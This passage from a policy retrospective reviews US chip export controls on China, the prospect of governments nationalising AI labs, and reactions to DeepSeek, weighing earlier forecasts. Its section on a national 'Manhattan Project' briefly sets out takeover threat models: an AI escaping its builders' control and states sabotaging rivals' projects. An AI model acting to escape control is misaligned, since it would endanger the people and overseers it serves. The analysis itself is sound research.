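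Governments may need to intervene when their country depends on a few foreign suppliers, as Germany depended on Chilean nitrates for explosives before the British blockade of the First World War. They may also need to protect industries where early leaders are hard to catch, such as aircraft engines. Chipmaking equipment fits both descriptions, and the two call for opposite policies. Withholding the machines from China exploits its dependence on them. But American firms, which had about half the world market, would then lose sales to European and Japanese competitors, and large sales help a company stay ahead in this industry. Ding and Dafoe thought dependence was getting too much attention. They thought AI mattered mainly because it would gradually improve the whole economy, as electricity had.

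Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, were keener on export controls. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, wanted strict controls on chipmaking equipment first, and warned that restricting chips alone would push China to make its own. After the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used locally designed ones, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, also put equipment first, but recommended that the United States and its allies keep selling China most chips for peaceful commercial use, so that China would stay dependent on them and they could cut off supplies for dangerous uses.

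Khan wrote that democracies controlling advanced chips could ensure AI was developed "safely and ethically". But he mostly meant preventing Chinese weapons and surveillance systems, not giving American labs more time for testing.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US president and Congress, gave its advice on chips and export controls in the part of its 2021 final report about winning the technology competition. *Blueprint for Action* (2021) set the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to normally deny licenses for exporting advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, to China. *Technology Protection* adds that controls should slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries. But the commission also warned that sweeping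 controls on general-use chips could hurt American competitiveness more than they helped it.

The camps overlapped socially. Flynn thanked Amanda Askell, Jade Leung and Remco Zwetsloot, and Leung and her co-authors had thanked Flynn and Zwetsloot. Still, the structural-risk authors deserve only modest credit for foreseeing the controls, because they identified the right target but mostly advised against the policy. The national security analysts came closer, but they were recommending a policy, and officials may act on a recommendation in a way they don't act on a forecast. Hardly anyone in either camp wanted the government to restrict the equipment and the chips together, as it then did.

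### How the controls work

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad rule restricting chip exports to China, according to its 2023 rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, so the commercial race that followed did not cause the controls. Earlier restrictions had kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019, according to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, and in 2020 the Commerce Department stopped foreign factories from using American equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

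The stated purpose was military. BIS described the controls as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The 2022 rule did this in several steps:

1. It set technical thresholds for chips. An exporter needed a licence to send China anything above them, and officials would normally refuse. This caught Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading chips for training AI.
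2. It restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself.
3. It stopped American personnel from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking.
4. It covered foreign products made with American technology, so a company could not avoid the rule by manufacturing elsewhere.

One of the measurements for chips was how fast they exchange data with each other, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. But a designer can slow the connections and leave most of the processing power intact, and Nvidia and others designed chips to fall just below the thresholds. In October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with "performance density", or processing power relative to the chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also required companies to notify it before selling some chips below the new limit, extended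 the controls to more chipmaking equipment, and required licenses for dozens more countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors.

None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and other Chinese firms.

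The Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted 18 allies and partners (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Buyers in most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the rental route stayed open.

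Its policy on individual chips changed several times:

| Nvidia chip | US decision on sales to China | How powerful is it? |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Banned in 2025, then allowed again the same year | The best chip China could legally buy until December 2025 |
| B30A | Blocked in November 2025 | More than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip at the time |
| H200 | Allowed from December 2025, with a licence and a 25 per cent fee | Almost six times as powerful as the H20 |
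| Blackwell | Still blocked | About 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training |

The comparisons come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as reported in The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* and Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). According to Reuters, officials saw the H200 decision as a compromise because they did not want to send China the newest chips but thought that sending none would help Huawei. This was close to the reasoning at CSET in 2020 and 2021, which the United States had set aside in its 2022 rule.

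The new policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list remote users in China and several other countries, and buyers must screen their own customers.

On 16 November 2026 BIS finally restricted Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.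 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) called the rule the administration's biggest expansion of these controls so far, although the rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

Khan listed control of cloud computing as an option in January 2021. Others in that period put more weight on inspectors' ability to count and track chips, but a company in another country can use a chip remotely while it stays where its licence says it is.

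### Did the controls slow China down?

China would have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and add another 1.3 million in 2027, according to Institute for Progress estimates cited in *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors. The think tank expected remote access to supply about half of the 2027 increase. A strictly enforced ban on remote access could therefore remove up to 650,000 H100s' worth of computing power, more than a fifth of what China would otherwise have by the end of 2027. The effect will probably be smaller, because the rule allows licences and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

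Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reported that renting supplied an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power before the rule, or roughly 400,000 H100s on the figure of 1.7 million. The US government's licences could matter more. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reported that it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The approved chips may not all be delivered, however. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) described reports that Chinese officials would let some companies buy H200s only in special circumstances.

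Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening.

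The shortage still seems to be real. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites an ABC News report that several Chinese labs are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. But after four years of controls, the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones on most tests. The gap might have been wider with better enforcement, or narrower without controls. Both sides also argued over what DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed about the controls' effect.

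The scorecard's claim that states would restrict technology is partly right. The United States clearly limited chip sales to China, but it has only partly enforced the limits. It also chose to allow some of the leakage, since it knew about chip rentals for almost two years before it closed that route.

### Did they speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that the equipment controls gave China a reason to develop its own tools and buy more from other countries. There is good evidence for the claim about buying from other countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that foreign toolmakers were selling billions of dollars of equipment a year to Chinese companies that American firms were barred from supplying. Ding and Dafoe had warned of this. The committee also concluded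 that controls aimed at particular companies had not done enough to stop China's progress in chipmaking, though it took this as a reason for wider controls.

The evidence on Chinese chips is more mixed. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that Chinese firms had worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and that Huawei's had improved significantly. Huawei has since said its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. American officials may have allowed H200 sales too late to restore China's dependence on American chips, if that was their aim.

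But China wanted to replace foreign chips even before the controls, and by Khan's estimate it was already giving its chip industry $15 billion a year in subsidies. The controls probably gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local chips, even inferior ones, which brought Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. The controls also made those chips harder to manufacture. CSET expected China to need at least a decade to build its own versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Huawei's best chip was still far behind Nvidia's in late 2025. So the controls seem to have increased China's effort to become self-reliant while making that effort less productive. It is too early to say which effect will be larger.

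### Would a longer lead buy time for safety?

If the controls hold China back, supporters can argue that American developers have less reason to rush and can use some of their lead for testing. This argument matches the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

The same formula shows how controls could raise enmity enough to cancel the benefit of a longer lead, as opponents fear. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. Suppose controls double the lead to 0.2 but also double enmity to 1. The safety level is still 0.2, and the risk of disaster is unchanged. If enmity more than doubled, the risk would rise. Nobody can measure either quantity for real countries, so the model helps clarify the disagreement but can't settle it.

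A more practical problem is that OpenAI's closest competitors are American. If Chinese labs fell two years behind, OpenAI would still be only weeks or months from Anthropic and Google, and would have almost as much reason to hurry. A national lead creates time for safety only if the country's companies agree to use it that way or their government makes them. The export controls don't create such an agreement or requirement. They may even increase competition at home, because chips taken from Chinese customers in Malaysia could go to American companies instead, according to the Mint article.

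A better case for the controls has little to do with racing. The US government said they were meant to keep computing power from the Chinese military. If they do, they may be worth having even if no lab runs any extra safety tests. Whether they also buy time for safety is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Did restriction lead to more restriction?

Khan thought China might answer chip controls with controls on raw materials, especially rare earths and gallium. China has done so since 2023, restricting minerals including gallium and germanium.

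The clearest exchange of restrictions came in 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls that applied worldwide. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, both governments suspended these measures for a year (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). The timing and the trade of one suspension for the other strongly suggest that the measures were related. They also show that restrictions can give each side something to bargain away, which a simple picture of escalation leaves out.

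China's draft export controls of October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies, move the contest from materials to AI itself. They fit the view that restrictions by one country lead the other to impose its own, since China would be limiting the same field that the United States had limited for four years. But they are a weaker test of that view than the rare-earth case. China's AI companies have nearly caught up, so it has technology worth protecting and might have wanted such rules even without American chip controls. The draft also came before the American rule on renting, so it can't have been a response to that.

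## Did governments take over the building of advanced AI?

By December 2026, private companies still owned and ran the leading AI labs in both the United States and China. This contradicts a claim that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe had only assumed in their model, so the claim is a miss on the scorecard. Other researchers had asked directly whether governments would take over, and they disagreed.

### What people expected before 2022

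Bostrom (2014) made the firmest prediction. In *Superintelligence*, he expected a government to try to nationalise an AI project inside its borders once officials believed a takeoff was near. Takeoff is his term for the rise from human-level AI to something far more capable. He thought a powerful state might also steal a foreign project, or destroy one it could not obtain.

All this depended on officials noticing in time, and Bostrom warned that they might not, because breakthroughs in AI are hard to forecast, companies might lobby against alarm, and political leaders might ignore their own intelligence agencies. He pointed out how much effort it took to start the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. The physicist Leo Szilard had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even after the project reached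 full scale.

Bostrom also thought AI projects would be hard to monitor, since the research needed only a personal computer. This was wrong for the most capable models, which need enormous data centres. AI projects have therefore been easier to monitor than he expected, but governments have not nationalised a lab. His prediction can still be right only if officials do not yet believe that a takeoff is close.

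In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan (2023) called the passage politically naive, particularly for assuming that technology companies were not already closely tied to the national security system. If they are, a government may be able to get much of what it wants from a lab without owning it.

Dafoe was less committed than Bostrom. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the new field, Dafoe (2018) thought it "possible" that states would try to control AI research, close it to outsiders and treat it as a matter of national security. He gave no probability for this and listed it as a question for others to study. In slides for a talk, Dafoe (2019) was still asking what levers the US government had over AI companies.

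The investor Ian Hogarth made a more modest forecast in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, and it has held up better. He expected states to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent, none of which requires a state to build advanced AI itself.

Jade Leung, then a doctoral student at Oxford, made the most detailed forecast. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), she studied how the US government, companies and researchers had struggled over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She found a rough pattern in which researchers make the first discoveries, often with government money. Companies then turn these into products and come to control most of the research, while the state becomes a customer. Later, when rivalry with another country grows or the public becomes worried, the state tries to regain influence, mainly through law, export controls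 and purchasing.

The pattern led to three predictions about AI. The state would use tools such as export controls to restrain companies and researchers, although these would work poorly on software. Some companies would sell to the armed forces and others would refuse. Researchers would lose influence over their employers, so the 2018 revolt at Google might prove an anomaly. In that revolt, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against a Pentagon drone project.

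Leung called her predictions conservative by design, since they only extended past trends. She said AI might be an exception if companies became powerful enough to escape the usual pattern, or if tension with China let the state organise them much more tightly than before. Of these writers, Leung gave the clearest reasons to expect companies to keep building AI while the state tried to steer them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield took private development for granted in their paper on cooperation.

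### The case for a government project

The idea of nationalisation returned in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He was nearly certain, and insisted that he was describing what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

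He suggested that the project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the labs, cloud companies and the government, and need not be literal nationalisation. That makes the forecast easier to satisfy, though a few ordinary contracts would still fall well short.

One of his reasons was that no start-up could stop China from stealing its models. Another was that no chief executive should personally command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also repeated the race argument that competition could push the labs to rush through the most dangerous period. The leader might want to use part of its lead to work on safety, but he thought this would require the Western labs to coordinate.

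This last reason is the strongest safety argument for a national project. A merger would end the domestic competition that makes American labs hurry, and the combined project could then use its entire lead over China for testing, though it might not. Aschenbrenner was not confident that the government would be competent, but he was confident that the alternative was worse.

The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) listed as the first of its ten key recommendations a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The recommendation had only two specific parts: Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating",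 which puts the government's orders ahead of everyone else's.

In *questions unasked and unanswered*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out that such a rating does not allow the government to seize anything, but would still put officials first in line for every Nvidia chip. He thought this came close to government command of any resource the project needed. Ball also noted that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seemed to appear nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report, and suspected that someone had inserted the recommendation as a test of public reaction. The Obsolete Newsletter complained that the commission had called for a race on "threadbare evidence".

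Ball objected mainly to the comparison with the atomic bomb. If AI is more like electricity or computers, it makes little sense to develop it in a single secret programme. The proposal also left basic questions open, such as who would choose between the labs' different technical approaches and whether their many foreign employees could take part. Ball later helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, so this scepticism was not limited to people outside government.

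A year later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) included no AGI programme among its public recommendations. The commission asked instead for tighter chip controls, a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030, and a government-owned drone factory run by a contractor. The factory proposal shows that the commission did not object to state ownership in principle. It may not have dropped the idea of an AGI programme, because it put one recommendation on technology competition with China in a classified annex.

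### Would a project cause the danger it was meant to prevent?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the assumptions of people who wanted a race, but argued that those assumptions were reasons against one. The assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) gains a decisive military advantage, and that other states understand this and want to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too suddenly for rivals to keep up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents.

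Katzke and Futerman found three dangers in this:

1. **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The racing state could avoid this risk only if rivals failed to see what was at stake, if it kept a vast project secret, or if rivals thought they could win, in which case its own victory would be in doubt.
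2. **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to make it safe.
3. **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage at home as abroad, which is hard to reconcile with democracy.

They concluded that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. If so, reliable inspections might be enough to prevent the race.

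The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but much weaker against a government that expects gradual economic and military gains from AI. Katzke and Futerman accepted that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their optimism about inspections is less convincing. They thought a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But in 2026 the most capable systems came from companies that sold them to the public, so inspectors would have had trouble telling where the civilian work ended.

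In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also feared that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China, which would be able to see the data centres from space. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They proposed using the threat of attack as a deterrent. They argued that a power has little reason to make a bid for dominance if it knows that its rivals will sabotage it, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

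Deterrence of this kind needs a line that everyone can recognise. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves through many releases and training runs, so a state might strike too late or attack a rival that was only training its next commercial model. The proposal might work better against one large government project at a single remote site than against half a dozen companies with data centres in several countries.

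### What the US government did

The largest American project of the period was private. In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* described Stargate as a step towards the project that Aschenbrenner had predicted. The comparison is fair on scale. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, which is close to Stargate's planned annual spending. But investors supplied the money, and the government did not gain control of what OpenAI built.

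Katzke and Futerman also wrote that the United States "seems to be moving in that direction" in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* in April 2025. In November 2025 Trump ordered a narrower programme, the Genesis Mission, though he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research in fields such as energy and materials. The aim was to speed up science, and the department turned to private AI companies for help.

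Defence contracts tied the labs to the state more directly. In mid-2025 the defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Leung had expected the best-known companies to be the most likely to refuse such work, but all four accepted it. Her prediction about researchers was more accurate, since Google's employees no longer kept the company out of military AI. But the contracts were small, worth at most $800 million in total, which was less than 1 per cent of what Stargate's backers planned to spend in an average year.

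A dispute in early 2026 showed how much pressure a government customer can apply. Anthropic refused to let the defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. They then labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute fits Leung's account, in which the state and companies depend on each other and fight over the terms, better than it fits the smooth partnership that Aschenbrenner imagined.

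From April 2026 the US government also gained more influence over the release of AI models. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government then took more interest in which models companies released and to whom, and by August it had a voluntary security review for models before release. The White House accord followed in September.

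The review may matter more to the race argument than Stargate or the Genesis Mission. If every lab must pass the same review, a careful lab loses less by waiting. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought drug regulation works this way. But a company can skip a voluntary review if it decides the delay would set it back too far.

### Did China go further?

China's government set a grander goal earlier, in a 2017 plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission counted AI among the industries to which Beijing directs massive subsidies. But the companies that make the best Chinese models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are private. The state holds small "golden shares" in units of some large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which give it a say in their decisions without making it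 the owner.

China began screening generative AI before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies offering it to the Chinese public have had to register with the authorities, and many must pass a security assessment. The rules are compulsory, unlike the American review, but they mostly concern political content, so they may do little about dangerous capabilities.

China does not seem to have merged its labs or pooled their computing power. Ball quoted Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying in 2024 that China could put a million Nvidia chips into one data centre if it chose, but "they just haven't had that centralization effort yet". In September 2026 ten Chinese companies were still releasing competing models. A secret project could also exist, but it would have to compete with them for already scarce chips.

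The US and China differ less than the usual contrast between market and state suggests. Both governments support AI companies, buy from them and restrict them. China's government has more power to command companies, but it too has mostly left competing companies to build frontier models.

### Why did governments hold back?

Private funding is probably the main reason governments have not taken over the building of advanced AI. In 1942 no investor would have paid for an atomic bomb, because the only customer was the government. AI has hundreds of millions of paying and non-paying users, and investors have supplied sums on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A state that wants advanced AI can therefore buy it for far less than it would cost to build.

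Taking over a lab would also be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, about 15 times the peak annual cost of the Manhattan Project in today's terms. Even after the government paid, the company's most valuable employees could resign.

Rivalry with China may also have worked against nationalisation, a possibility few of the early writers considered. Merging labs with different methods, computers and loyalties could easily take six months, which is longer than the lead of about four months that they hold over the best open models on some measures. An official who fears China therefore has a good reason to leave the companies alone. This is an inference, since governments have not published their reasons for not nationalising the labs. But it would explain why talk of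 a race increased in Washington while the proposal for a single national project received less attention.

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner would say that governments have not taken over because it is too early. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to darken in 2026 or 2027 and the government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast has not yet failed. Some of the warning signs he described have appeared, including AI that is alarmingly good at hacking. But governments responded with reviews and agreements, and Congress has not approved the trillions of dollars he expected. His forecast therefore looks less likely than it did in 2024, though he also thought the state would act late and then all at once, as it did over Covid.

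### What could still bring a takeover?

A government would most likely take over if its officials believed that a takeoff was near, the trigger Bostrom named. Anthropic's timeline puts recursive self-improvement in early 2027. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, a government might decide it could not leave the decisions to a company, especially if it thought China was about to centralise its own effort. Aschenbrenner expected the discovery that China had stolen a leading model to have a similar effect. A war or a seriously damaging cyberattack might also have that effect.

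The government could also end up with a stake in a lab after a financial crisis, a possibility the early writers paid little attention to. The labs have promised to spend far more on computing than they earn. In 2008 the US government took almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG because officials feared the consequences of letting it fail, and in 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for industrial and security reasons. If a lab that the armed forces relied on ran out of money, officials might rescue it in return for a stake.

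Public ownership need not mean control by one state. Bostrom has since sketched an AGI company in which governments and citizens around the world could buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Rival powers would then profit from the same project and have less reason to sabotage it, but they would have to trust the host country not to seize the data centres in a crisis.

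## What did the reactions to DeepSeek show?

If the race argument is right, developers and governments will hurry and take less care when a rival seems to be catching up. January 2025 was a test of this, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, suddenly seemed close to the best American labs.

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general language model. It released R1 in January, after training V3 further by rewarding it for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Through this training, the model learned to reason at length before replying. DeepSeek released the weights of both models. R1 did about as well on reasoning tests as o1, which OpenAI had announced only four months earlier. But Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, judged R1 worse than o1 in many cases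 and noted that DeepSeek had not mentioned tests on which R1 did not lead.

### What did the training cost include?

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek said that training V3 had cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The extra training for R1 cost another $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

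DeepSeek's total spending was far higher than the famous figure. Patel and colleagues estimated that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs, though DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer. They said the famous figure covered only part of the total, like one item on a bill of materials.

Still, the figure was probably accurate for what it covered. Epoch AI found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported its training cost. V3 was also unusually efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 11 times as many chip hours as V3, on better chips, for similar or worse results.

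Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that V3 contained real engineering advances, but thought its cost was roughly what the existing trend predicted. In an essay that January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year, and he thought V3 was only as good as an American model trained for half the money. Together, these estimates meant V3 could cost an eighth as much as year-old American models without breaking the trend. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it spent $40 million, an eighth would be $5 million. Amodei had a commercial reason to play down a competitor, but Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of fourfold yearly progress.

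### Why did investors react so strongly?

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell nearly 17 per cent, from $142.62 to $118.51. Athrappully (2025) reported that this reduced its market value by $593.7 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. US stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion.

Investors worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers could build good models with less computing power. But DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier. Google had also released a reasoning model a month before R1 that was cheaper to use than R1 and did better on the three tests Google reported. It attracted none of the same excitement, which Patel and colleagues attributed partly to poor marketing and partly to surprise that R1 came from China. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reported that DeepSeek's app had also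 become the most popular free app in Apple's store over the weekend. Like ChatGPT, the app made the competition visible because anyone could try it.

The worry about demand for chips was probably mistaken. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because AI companies usually put any savings into training better models. Patel and colleagues saw prices for Nvidia's H100 chips rising. But the race argument depends on how close a rival seems, so the panic can still be used to test it, even if the worry was mistaken.

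### Did anyone speed up?

Meyer (2025) reported that President Trump called DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" and said American industry should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Trump also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. He hoped American companies could find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions", according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025).

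Sam Altman's response at OpenAI came closer to confirming the prediction. On the evening of the crash, he called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". He also said OpenAI would mostly continue with its research plans, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Quartz reported that OpenAI had been planning since December to launch it around the end of January, although the timing makes it look like a response to DeepSeek. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would release it in about two weeks. In the same post, which Windows Central (2025) quoted in full, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested the model for safety. OpenAI also published a system card with the model. It had meant to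 release the larger o3 shortly afterwards but did not until April.

Altman's promise is therefore good evidence that he felt pressure, but the release that followed was neither early nor obviously less careful. OpenAI may have moved up other releases, but only its internal plans could show that. The company was already hurrying, with Google and Anthropic close behind, so one more rival may have made little difference. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had perhaps joined the few companies able to train the best models, but that people were "way overreacting". ChatGPT had been a much bigger shock to Google in 2022.

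It is equally hard to credit DeepSeek with the fall in prices, because they were already falling quickly before R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost developers about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4 had 15 months earlier, and did better on almost every test. R1 was cheap too, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling access at cost to gain customers.

DeepSeek's success also could not have been the reason for the best-known change in American safety policy, because President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI the week before the crash. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used DeepSeek to defend the decision afterwards, writing that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" the order, NBC DFW reported.

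Companies also used the argument. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing, and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws. In August 2026 the economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote in The Korea Times that American technology companies' main argument against regulation was the fear of losing ground to China. These companies had commercial reasons to oppose regulation anyway, so DeepSeek may have changed their lobbying more than their goals.

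### How did one event support opposite policies?

Amodei wrote in an essay that DeepSeek's progress made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He feared that if China could get that many, it would direct more of its talent and money towards military uses and might take a commanding lead. If it could not, he thought the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. His case was about military power, and the essay did not argue that a longer lead would give American labs more time for safety work.

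Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that US export controls might be speeding up China's progress by making its engineers use limited computing power more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls.

The technical details partly support Brookings. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the 2022 rules. Its engineers worked around this by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. But communication is a bottleneck in training any very large model of this type, and Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

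R1 was also a poor test of whether controls could work. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the controls, and the United States had allowed sales of the H800 until October 2023. Even so, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been a problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". SemiAnalysis later found that DeepSeek served its users slowly to keep as much computing power as possible for research, and that controls had limited Chinese companies' capacity to serve customers.

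So DeepSeek's success does not show whether the controls were worth having. Few of the people who cited it seem to have changed their minds. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before, so he, like Sacks, was defending an earlier position.

### Did Chinese labs copy American models?

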